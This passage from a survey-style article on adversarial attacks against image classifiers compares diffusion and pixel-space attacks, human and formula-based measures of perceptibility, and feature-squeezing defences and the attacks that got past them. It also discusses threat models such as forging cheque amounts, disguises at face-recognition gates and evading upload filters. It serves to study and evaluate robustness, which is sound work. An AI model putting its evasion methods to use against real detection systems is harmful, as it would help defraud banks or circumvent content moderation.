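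Generators can also replace objects or parts of them. In one of Zheng's examples, a cat lost its mouth and gained a strange paw. He argues that people tolerate such changes better than noise patterns because they still see a cat. That may be true of someone who only glances at the picture, but someone who looks longer can see that the mouth is missing.

Zheng also tried an earlier diffusion attack on ImageNet-style photographs, which shares the name DiffAttack with the face attack above. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement* (2025) calls it the first attack to use diffusion models. With default settings, the attack turned a vegetable in the middle of one photograph into something else and erased a watermark from the background. Denoising probably removes watermarks and grain for the same reason, which is that both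 are unlikely in the natural photographs the model has learned to generate.

Ahmadieh and Karimian report that the make-up attack DiffAM gives faces heavy purple tones, and that Adv-Diffusion warps facial proportions and damages hair and background. They judged these competitors' methods by a few examples, but the DiffAIM paper also reports that Adv-Diffusion damages backgrounds.

### Noise in a latent code

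An attack through a latent code can still leave something close to noise. For a 256 × 256 photograph, Stable Diffusion's code has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image's 196,608 colour values. But the code is laid out like a coarse picture, with four numbers for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, so an attacker can alter each block almost separately. That isn't possible when 20 numbers describe a whole digit. Codes that compress less allow even more noise, unless the attack limits the changes in some other way.

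Shaar and colleagues attacked classifiers by optimising Stable Diffusion's latent code and found that local, high-frequency artefacts built up in the code over many steps. To suppress them, they blurred the change to the code every ten steps. In a test without their other refinements, this raised the SSIM from 0.61 to 0.77 but lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%, so the fine changes had evidently helped to fool the classifiers. The finished attack's perturbations were still smoother than those of the pixel-space attacks in the comparison.

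This smoothness didn't make the changes hard to see. Eight people looked at 50 images from each method, one at a time, and said whether each was original or modified. The success rates are averages over nine classifiers for images made with ResNet-50.

| Images | Judged to be original | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | |
| DiffAttack (2023) | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM (pixel-space) | 19.2% | 52.2% |
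| Shaar and colleagues | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA (pixel-space) | 11.5% | 83.4% |

People spotted the new latent attack about as often as GI-FGSM, perhaps partly because its changes are large. The attack has a nominal limit of 16 out of 255 per colour value, but it only penalises larger changes instead of forbidding them. Its PSNR of 22.26 corresponds to a typical change of about 20, which is above the nominal limit.

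DiffAttack's images passed as originals much more often, but they fooled the classifiers less. Participants had no originals to compare the images with, so they could easily have overlooked a replaced vegetable or a missing watermark.

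## How can one measure what people see in an adversarial image?

The most reliable way is to ask people, but the result depends on the question. A viewer can judge whether an image differs visibly from its original, whether it looks natural on its own, or what it shows. Researchers often speak of "perceptual quality" for all three, although an image can pass any one of these tests and fail another:

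| Altered image | Looks the same as the original | Looks natural on its own | People give it the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 with white dots in the corners | No | No | Yes |
| A photograph whose watermark has disappeared | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 4 redrawn as a neat 9 | No | Yes | No |
| A photograph with a watermark, changed by 1/255 per value | Yes | No | Yes |
| A scrawled 4 that people always read as a 9, changed by 1/255 per value | Yes | Yes | No |

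Papernot and colleagues' study of JSMA digits tested only whether people still gave the digits their original labels. Most formulas compare an adversarial image with its original, so at best they estimate how visible the change is.

### Equal norms, unequal visibility

If the upright 1 from the earlier example, a white stroke 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right, twenty pixels turn black and twenty turn white. This change has an L2 norm of about 6.3 and an L∞ norm of 1, but few people would notice it without seeing the original. FGSM at ε = 0.25 mottles the whole background, even though its L2 norm after clipping is smaller, about 5.

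The same happens with photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a classifier. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8, about nine times what it would be if every value had changed by 8/255. The pictures still looked much like the originals.

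Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how large a change has to be before people see it. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed the attention checks. If a norm matched human vision, its value at this point would be the same for every kind of change to a given photograph. The medians were far apart (pixel values here run from 0 to 255):

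| Photograph and norm | Change that people noticed at a low value | Change that people noticed at a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, L1 (sum of all changes) | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | FGSM: 1,068,581 |
| Macaw, L2 | PGD: 1,049 | Every value moved equally towards mid-grey: 4,402 |
| Cat, L∞ | A block of 101 × 101 pixels: 12 | A block of 8 × 12 pixels: 35 |

In L2 norms, the panda figures are about 530 for the scattered pixels and about 2,060 for FGSM. Most people would therefore plainly see a change with an L2 norm of 1,000 if it consisted of scattered pixels, but would not see it if it were FGSM texture.

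Another comparison rules out every norm of this family, because they all depend only on how many values change and by how much, not on where the changes are. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. People noticed the random changes at a median strength of 62 and those around the eyes at 37.

Of the measures the study tested, the L3 norm (the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes) was the best approximation, but its values still varied a lot. The study used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original whenever they liked, which an ordinary viewer can't do.

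### Small norms that mislead people

A small norm doesn't guarantee that people will see the same thing either. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what small images showed. Each person saw only one kind: unaltered images, adversarial images meant to fool only a network, or images meant to fool people as well. The two altered sets had similar or equal norms.

For the digits, a member of the team edited 75 images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible, while a network output its label. The comparison set came from JSMA. For CIFAR-10, the researchers steered gradient attacks towards images either structurally similar to the original or different from it. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

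| Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 of about 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the strongest evidence against norms, because the hand edits changed about as many pixels as JSMA normally does. The CIFAR-10 limits were generous. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 out of 255, roughly three times the usual 8, and the researchers chose the L2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no established one. They acknowledge that stricter limits might prevent such changes from misleading people, but might also prevent some attacks on networks.

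### SSIM and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. For each window, it multiplies three terms:

brightness: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are relatively bright in both. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by values near zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

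Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in a window by 0.03, so that the L2 norm is always the same. With the usual constants (0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045), the scores are:

| Window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth cheek (average 0.70, standard deviation 0.02) | Every pixel brighter | 0.999 |
| Smooth cheek | Random mixture of brighter and darker | 0.65 |
| Hair (standard deviation 0.2) | Random mixture of brighter and darker | 0.99 |

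SSIM thus gives a high score to changes that keep light and dark areas in the same places, and it penalises grain much more on a cheek than in hair. This is closer to what people notice, but SSIM can also score similar images too low and altered ones too high. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for a slightly transformed picture of a horse that people would consider similar. Exchanging the faces of two actors left the score at 0.95, while adding noise to the original photograph lowered it to 0.87. SSIM can miss a changed face because the face may occupy a small share of the windows, even when it is all that matters to the viewer.

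Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a trained image network responds to two pictures. At each position in several layers, it scales the network's internal values to a standard length and calculates the differences between the pictures. It then combines them:

LPIPS = sum over layers of [average over positions of the sum of (weight × difference)²]

The developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A score of 0 means the network responds identically to both pictures. LPIPS gives lower scores to changes that preserve the textures and shapes the network responds to, so replacing some blades of grass with similar ones may raise the score only slightly, even if many pixels change.

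This dependence on a network is also a weakness, because adversarial perturbations are designed to change a network's responses. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler measure of the same type, the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of the network Inception V3. The median distance at which people could just notice a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots on the macaw and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation, so the measure greatly exaggerated how visible the PGD change was. The researchers had made that perturbation against the same network, which is an especially hard case for the measure, and they didn't test LPIPS.

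LPIPS can also hardly change when an image changes visibly. Because LPIPS is computed by a neural network, an attacker could in principle use its gradient with respect to the image to search for such a change. The large, lighting-like changes in *Demiguise Attack* come from a similar search.

### Fifteen measures and eighteen viewers

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues built a database to find out which formulas match people's judgments (*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, 2019). They altered each of 12 ImageNet photographs with six pixel-space attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 images. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and BIM with momentum. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image next to its original and rated the damage from 5 ("imperceptible") to 1 ("very annoying").

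The researchers compared the average ratings with fifteen fidelity measures and three norms. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the images exactly as the viewers did. The linear correlation shows how well a measure predicts the ratings after a curve is fitted.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most apparent distortion (MAD) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
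| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 norm | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L∞ norm | 0.645 | 0.517 |

MAD, the best of the fidelity measures, treats faint and obvious distortions differently. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging adversarial images and that fidelity measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this less clearly for the L2 norm, because only MAD ordered the images better than L2 did. PSNR has the same rank correlation as L2 because both are calculated from the same squared changes. The L∞ norm did much worse, perhaps because a single strongly changed pixel can determine its value.

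The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of images. FGSM's ε ranged from 0.002 to 0.4, so some images looked untouched and others ruined, and almost any measure that rises with the amount of noise can separate them. The test included no shifts, colour edits or generated images, for which L2 matches what people see much less well.

### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER*, the largest test of semantic attacks in this comparison, collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people for three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. Each participant saw 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial ones from a single attack. They rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), in most cases without seeing the original, so the study measured whether images looked natural on their own.

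Before starting, participants had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers later used clearly damaged pictures and pictures containing written instructions to check whether participants were still paying attention. They had also removed photographs with watermarks, borders or obvious filters from the real set, since people might reasonably have rated those as modified.

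The three colour attacks were Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation shift, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, which recolours parts of a picture with a colourisation network. Of the diffusion attacks, DiffAttack changes a picture's latent code, AdvPP uses a generative model to stay close to the original's content, and ACA searches the latent space for a new version of the whole picture. All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The last column shows how many of the adversarial images GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated as modified.

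| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, adversarial | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

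None of the attacks produced images that came close to passing as real, and even AdvPP's scored more than a point below real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA tests, people were also less sure about the real photographs and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19, which suggests that these images were harder to judge. Newer methods didn't always look better, as the simple hue-and-saturation shift had a smaller gap between real and adversarial scores than DiffAttack did.

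The statistical test in *SCOOTER* starts from the assumption that real and adversarial images differ. An ordinary test can't show that two sets look alike, because it may find no significant difference simply from having too few participants. *SCOOTER* treats the two sets as equivalent if their mean ratings differ by no more than 0.2, and it checks this with two one-sided tests. One must reject the possibility that real images score more than 0.2 below adversarial ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 above, each with a p-value below 0.05.

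For all six attacks, the p-value for the second possibility was 1.000. Failing to prove equivalence does not prove a difference, but a one-sided p-value this close to 1 means that the opposite test would give a value close to 0. This is very strong evidence that real images score more than 0.2 higher. The researchers later tested a seventh attack, designed to transfer between networks, and it also failed the equivalence test, with a gap of about 1.0.

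These results contrast sharply with the earlier study of cAdv in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, where participants saw an original and an adversarial image together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. The difference in viewing time could explain part of the contrast. The choice of target network could too, because an adversarially trained network may force an attacker to make stronger colour changes. *SCOOTER*'s participants had also just practised spotting modified pictures, so they were probably more suspicious than people looking at photos in everyday life.

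The study has other limits. The median participant was 29, South Africans were overrepresented, and people used their own screens. All the adversarial images in the main tests were made for one network. Participants rated only how modified a picture looked. This matters most for ACA, whose pictures only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form. Some of them may no longer fit their original label.

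GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real, and using it to rate every image from an attack would cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. It reliably detected four of the six attacks but missed most AdvPP images, which were also the hardest for people to detect. GPT-4o could therefore rule out a conspicuous attack cheaply, but if it rates an attack's images as real, that is only weak evidence that people would be fooled.

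### Why formulas failed on these images

*SCOOTER* also compared its human ratings with fifteen measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, and found none that worked reliably across all six attacks. TOPIQ, which is based on a trained network, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for the hue-and-saturation attack, but at most about 0.3 for most others and slightly negative for cAdv. SSIM's correlation was only 0.07 for the hue-and-saturation attack.

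These figures are far below those of Fezza and colleagues, partly because Fezza's viewers compared each image with its original, as the formulas do, while *SCOOTER*'s viewers judged whether each image, seen on its own, looked modified. The images in each *SCOOTER* test also came from one attack with fixed settings, so the strength of the attack varied less.

Noise in the ratings probably lowered the correlations as well. Each Natural Color Fool image received fewer than two ratings on average, compared with 18 per image in Fezza's study. But AdvPP images received about ten each, and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10, so the small number of ratings can't fully explain the low correlations.

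Measures that compare whole sets of images did no better. The Fréchet distance, calculated here from the internal values of a different network than usual, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ratings. The number of images may explain part of this reversal, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP produced only 241 successful images while Natural Color Fool produced about 2,700.

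An attacker can let people guide the search instead of using a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), a computer generates a small group of altered images, a person picks those that look most like the original, and the computer produces the next group from them. This repeats until the classifier gives a wrong label, which took around ten rounds of questions in the experiments. Choosing between images is easier for people than giving a distance as a number. Different people made similar choices, which sometimes differed from those based on the L1 norm.

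### Does the image still deserve its label?

If altering a 3 turns it into a 5, a classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong, even though it is robust to the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made such images for *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their program takes a digit, finds the closest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and adds as much of the difference between the two images as the norm limit allows. One 3 became a 5 after only 20 pixels changed.

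They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the people labelling an image agreed on a new digit. The results for 100 test digits were:

| Change | Success at giving the digit a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ limit of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ limit of 0.3, made by hand | 26% |
| L∞ limit of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ limit of 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

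With ε = 0.4, a faded original stroke and a newly drawn one can differ by only 0.2 in pixel value, so people may read them as parts of one digit.

This also matters for certified defences. One defence guaranteed that 87% of test digits would keep their original label under any change up to ε = 0.4. On the researchers' images, it agreed with people only 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% when a person had. The guarantee held, but the original label was no longer correct for many of these images.

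Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always respects labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. One example of each digit would then be enough to classify any new digit, because the nearest example would always have the right label. A simple formula is therefore unlikely to determine whether an altered image has kept its label.

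Software testers face the same problem when they generate new images to find a classifier's mistakes. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the task. A valid image need not be realistic, since an edited dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal. It also need not keep its original label, since a 4 that has turned into a clear 9 is still a valid digit.

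Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on three classification tasks with the help of 220 people. Two generators altered pixels, two used generative models, and one stored digits as curves and moved their control points. According to automated checks, 84% of the generated images were valid, but the images didn't always keep their expected label. The automated checks matched people's judgments 78% of the time.

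Those checks redraw each new image with a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier, and reject the image if the redrawn version differs too much from it. The researchers found that this works less well for detailed pictures, and for simple ones that look unlike the training data but are still clear to people. A good redrawing also doesn't show that people would still give the image its original label, because a VAE trained on all ten digits should redraw a 9 well even if it started as a 4. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using human labels.

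Human labels can depend on how long people look. As Sharif and colleagues note, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed in 2018 that adversarial images can mislead people as well as networks. Their participants had limited time to view each image, and the perturbations were larger than attackers usually allow. But brief viewing isn't always necessary to mislead people. In Sharif and colleagues' own experiments, perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.1 lowered people's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 79%, even when the images were meant to fool only the network. That network was adversarially trained, so the perturbations may have contained visible traits of other classes.

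## Should an attack be judged by how it looks or by how often it succeeds?

Appearance matters if a person sees the image before the classifier's decision takes effect, because visible noise can expose an attack that fools the classifier every time. Otherwise, the noise doesn't hinder the attacker. The success rate matters in both cases, but it means little unless people would still give the image its original label.

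### Arguments for judging the image

An attacker who may change an image without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing a 3 with an 8. Researchers therefore have to exclude some images, and they sometimes do this by eye. Xu and colleagues left DeepFool out of their MNIST tests because the digits it produced looked unrecognisable. They suspect that DeepFool's assumption of flat boundaries between classes didn't hold for their network.

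A norm limit also stops an attacker from replacing the whole image, and no one has to inspect the results to enforce it. But the limit has to be tight, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any digit uniform grey.

Another argument is that a guard, a moderator or a bank clerk may notice the noise. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, replies that no one can check every input to a system that processes millions of images, and that an attacker can wait until nobody is watching. But occasional checks still catch persistent attackers. If a clerk looks at a random 1% of images, a single noisy image has a 99% chance of going unseen, but an attacker who submits 300 has a 95% chance of having at least one inspected.

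Visible patterns might also help software to recognise an attack. JSMA's white dots resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which image-processing programs routinely remove.

### Filtering out grain and specks

Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a defence they call feature squeezing. It simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. For digits, they used two filters:

- Reducing the bit depth to 1 rounds every pixel to black or white, with a cutoff at 0.5. If FGSM raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding makes it black again. A pixel that JSMA has turned white stays white.
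- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. A lone white dot in a 3 × 3 window has eight black neighbours, so the median is 0 and the dot disappears. FGSM's grain survives more often because it covers so many pixels.

The table shows how many digits the classifier labelled correctly after each filter. JSMA's target was always the next digit, such as a 4 for a 3.

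| Filter | FGSM | JSMA | Clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 27% | 99.4% |
| Rounding to black or white | 92% | 50% | 99.3% |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | 61% | 62% | 99.3% |
| Median, 3 × 3 window | 59% | 82% | 99.0% |

Rounding worked best against the grain, and median smoothing worked best against the specks, as the argument predicts.

To detect attacks, Xu and colleagues compared the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering and added up the absolute differences. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the classifier moves from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. They set a threshold that at most 5% of clean training images exceeded, and flagged any image above it. On MNIST, rounding combined with a 2 × 2 median filter flagged 98.2% of successful adversarial images across all the attacks, including every one made with FGSM or JSMA.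 It also flagged 4.0% of clean digits.

Matching the filter to the pattern matters less for detection than for restoring labels. Rounding alone flagged every successful JSMA image, though it restored only about half of the labels. Its threshold was 0.0005, so a tiny shift in the probabilities was enough to flag an image. But against Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, rounding flagged only about 56% of the successful images, while the 3 × 3 median filter flagged 89% to 100%.

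Colour photographs are a problem for the argument. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of filters flagged all of the successful images from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but only 20.8% of those from FGSM, even though FGSM's perturbations had more than twice the L2 norm. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters suit small perturbations better than large ones, so a simple filter may not remove a pattern even when people can see it.

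### Attacks that get past the filters

The attackers in those tests didn't know about the filters. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same kind of defence with full knowledge of it. For median smoothing, they treated the filter as part of the classifier. Rounding has no useful gradient because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so they started the search from many random points and checked after each step whether the rounded image still fooled the classifier.

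The attacks succeeded on every digit against each filter. Median smoothing with a 3 × 3 window didn't require larger changes to the images. The average L2 norm was 1.29, compared with 1.38 without a filter. Rounding raised it to 3.86, which is equivalent to raising about 60 black pixels halfway to white. A change survives rounding only if it moves a pixel across 0.5, so rounding removes faint grain on a black background. He and colleagues found that the combined detector was not much stronger than rounding alone.

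Xu and colleagues reran this attack against their final detector, which had a much lower threshold than the version He's team defeated. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of digits, down from 100%. They also objected that many of the images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1%. But that limit strongly favours their defence, because an attacker can't push a fully black pixel past 0.5 by adding 0.3.

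They then varied the rounding cutoff at random, which reduced the untargeted success rate to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs brought it back up to 46.5%, but with even larger changes to the digits.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the detector without adapting their attacks to it. They used EAD, a version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. They required the wrong class to lead by a wider margin, which makes the mistake more likely to survive filtering. Raising the required margin from 10 to 30 increased EAD's untargeted success rate on MNIST from 24% to 95%, and the average L2 norm of the changes rose from 2.29 to 3.26.

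Iterative FGSM also reached 100% success, but on MNIST its largest change averaged 0.9, and Sharma and Chen acknowledge that it clearly distorted the digits. On CIFAR-10, an average largest change of 0.07 was enough.

Sharma and Chen describe EAD's digits as having minimal visual distortion, although at a margin of 30 the largest change averaged 0.96, so some pixels went almost from black to white. Neither they nor Xu's team asked viewers to rate the images. On MNIST, feature squeezing therefore failed if only the success rate counts, but it held up well against He's attack under a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed so little extra change that it is hard to argue the defence worked under either criterion.

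### Success within a fixed norm

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation δ whose norm stays within ε. Researchers then report

error under attack = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

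where f is the classifier, y is the original label, and δ is the most damaging perturbation that the attack found.

This has practical advantages. Two laboratories that use the same network, images, ε and attack settings should get nearly the same figure, and neither has to recruit participants. A benchmark can keep the images, ε and attack settings constant and rank classifiers by their accuracy under attack. A fixed limit also gives mathematicians a precise claim to prove, and certified defences rely on such proofs. When ε is small, researchers can usually assume that the original label still applies.

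Researchers still followed the convention in 2026. Crawford and colleagues ran PGD within fixed limits, and Shaar and colleagues set a nominal limit even for their latent attack.

However, the figure is less objective than it looks, because an attack may miss the most damaging perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attacks showed were weaker than first reported. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network.

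They suggest looking for "hardness inversion", where a classifier appears more robust against an attacker who has more freedom. Suppose a classifier is 40% accurate under a targeted attack and 60% accurate under an untargeted one. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed perturbations that the targeted attack found. Such checks catch some faulty tests, but passing them doesn't show that the attack found every perturbation that would succeed.

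The assumption about labels also doesn't always hold, since Tramèr and colleagues changed which digit people saw while staying within a norm limit. A proof that the classifier's output won't change therefore doesn't guarantee that the output should stay the same.

### A cheque reader, a face gate and an upload filter

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but can usually use an obvious one instead. Many attackers don't start from a given image, and some don't need to fool the classifier. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than designing a subtle perturbation and works in any light.

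Suppose a bank's software reads the amounts on cheques and no person checks them. Someone receives a cheque for £100 and adds marks that make the software read £900. Visible specks around the 1 don't matter as long as the scanner captures them, so the attack should be judged by its success rate on real scanned cheques. A norm limit would exclude marks that anyone can make with a pen. The 1 should still look like a 1 to people, because otherwise the attacker has forged a different amount and the software has read it correctly. If the bank inspects disputed cheques later, a less conspicuous mark is easier to pass off as an accident, but how conspicuous it is doesn't affect the software's first reading.

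Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a guarded gate, where cameras look for the faces of people banned from an area, while guards make sure that visitors' faces are uncovered and watch for suspicious behaviour. The guards don't know what the banned people look like, so a disguise has to look like a real face but can look completely different from the attacker's own. Similarity to an original photograph, whether measured by L2 norm or SSIM, is irrelevant here. The best measure is the share of attempts that get past both the cameras and the guards, which means testing whether the disguise looks natural on its own.

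An average success rate can also understate the danger at this gate. If ten banned people each have an independent 10% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The group can also choose whoever is easiest to disguise, whereas the standard test assigns the attacker a random starting image.

If the gate instead admits only approved people, the attacker has to pass for one of them, and a guard might compare the attacker's face with the stored photograph. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a convincing prosthetic would then be a better choice than patterned glasses, which fool only the software. If there is no guard, the disguise doesn't have to look natural.

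When someone tries to evade an upload filter, the people who see the altered video may want the attack to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will accept cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen if they can still follow the fight. Pirates already make these large, obvious changes, and a small norm limit would exclude nearly all such changes. A test should therefore count an attack as successful if the filter misses the video and people can still watch it.

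Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a person also has to preserve the content, because viewers must recognise the victim. Visual noise matters little unless it hides the victim's face.

If attackers keep using the same method, the operators of an upload service can also respond after an attack by collecting the images and training a detector on them. A repeating grid could then be a weakness, even if no viewer minds it. But attackers who can study the new detector may change their method to evade it, as He and colleagues did with feature squeezing.

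### A limit on perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, keep a fixed limit but try to make it match human vision. No formula defines the set of all changes to a natural image that people can't see, so they approximate it with the images whose LPIPS distance from the original is at most ε. They leave out the weights that LPIPS's developers fitted to human judgements, because LPIPS also works well without them.

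Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), searches for an image that maximises

(highest score of a wrong class − score of the correct class) − λ × max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily beyond it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image inside the limit.

They also adapted PGD. Under an LPIPS limit, the best small step depends on how strongly each change affects LPIPS, rather than following the sign of the gradient. In the simplest case, where changes affect LPIPS independently, the attacker divides the gradient for each change by the square of its effect on LPIPS. Suppose a patch of grain and a slight change of texture would raise the loss equally fast, but the grain raises LPIPS four times as fast. The best step then contains sixteen times as much texture change as grain.

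To make classifiers more robust, Laidlaw and colleagues trained them on images from a faster version of LPA. They tested these classifiers on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, against five attacks they hadn't used in training. Two had L∞ and L2 limits, and the others moved parts of the image, recoloured it, or altered the frequency components used in JPEG compression. An image counted as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five attacks on it.

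| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| PGD with an L∞ limit | 0.5% |
| PGD with an L2 limit | 12.3% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 32.5% |

This is strong evidence that training within one norm gives little protection against other kinds of change. The perceptual method generalised much better, although the classifier still failed on about two thirds of the images. LPA did more damage than the older attacks and lowered the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

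In a study on Mechanical Turk, Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements of seven kinds of perturbation. But LPIPS didn't reliably predict the later ratings in *SCOOTER*, though most of those viewers didn't see the original image. An LPIPS limit also has the weaknesses of the network it relies on, and it is harder to work with than a norm because Laidlaw and colleagues could only approximate the best step and the return to the allowed range.

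Borji's objection applies to any limit meant to keep changes invisible, however well it matches human vision. He argues that mistakes on visibly altered images matter just as much and may be more common. A conspicuous sticker beside a banana can make a classifier see a toaster, but a perceptual limit may exclude this attack. Borji would count any altered image that fools the classifier, as long as its correct label stays the same. He would also plot accuracy against the strength of the change. Two classifiers might both be 60% accurate at ε = 8/255, but 40% and 5% accurate at 16/255. A test at 8/255 alone would miss that difference. His essay proposes this approach but doesn't test it.

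### Counting only images that keep their label

Researchers can combine the success rate with human judgement by counting an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong and people still give the image its original label. This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier no longer gives the original label | 900 | 750 |
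| People still give these digits the original label | 600 | 720 |
| Ordinary success rate | 90% | 75% |
| Success rate counting only valid images | 60% | 72% |

Attack A might work through a latent space and turn some 4s into digits that people read as 9s. Attack B might leave grainy noise on every digit but rarely change which digit people see.

The score depends on the denominator. If researchers divide by the number of images that fooled the classifier, A scores 67% and B scores 96%. Song and colleagues reported this kind of figure for their latent attack. It measures how often the attack preserves the label, but an attack that fooled the classifier on only ten digits out of 1,000 would score 100% if people still read all ten correctly.

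Researchers can reduce the number of human labels they need by sampling. In this example, getting five opinions on every image that fooled the classifier would require 8,250 answers. Getting five opinions on a random 100 of those images from each attack would require 1,000. The estimated difference of 12 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a sample of this size would usually be enough to show that B is ahead.

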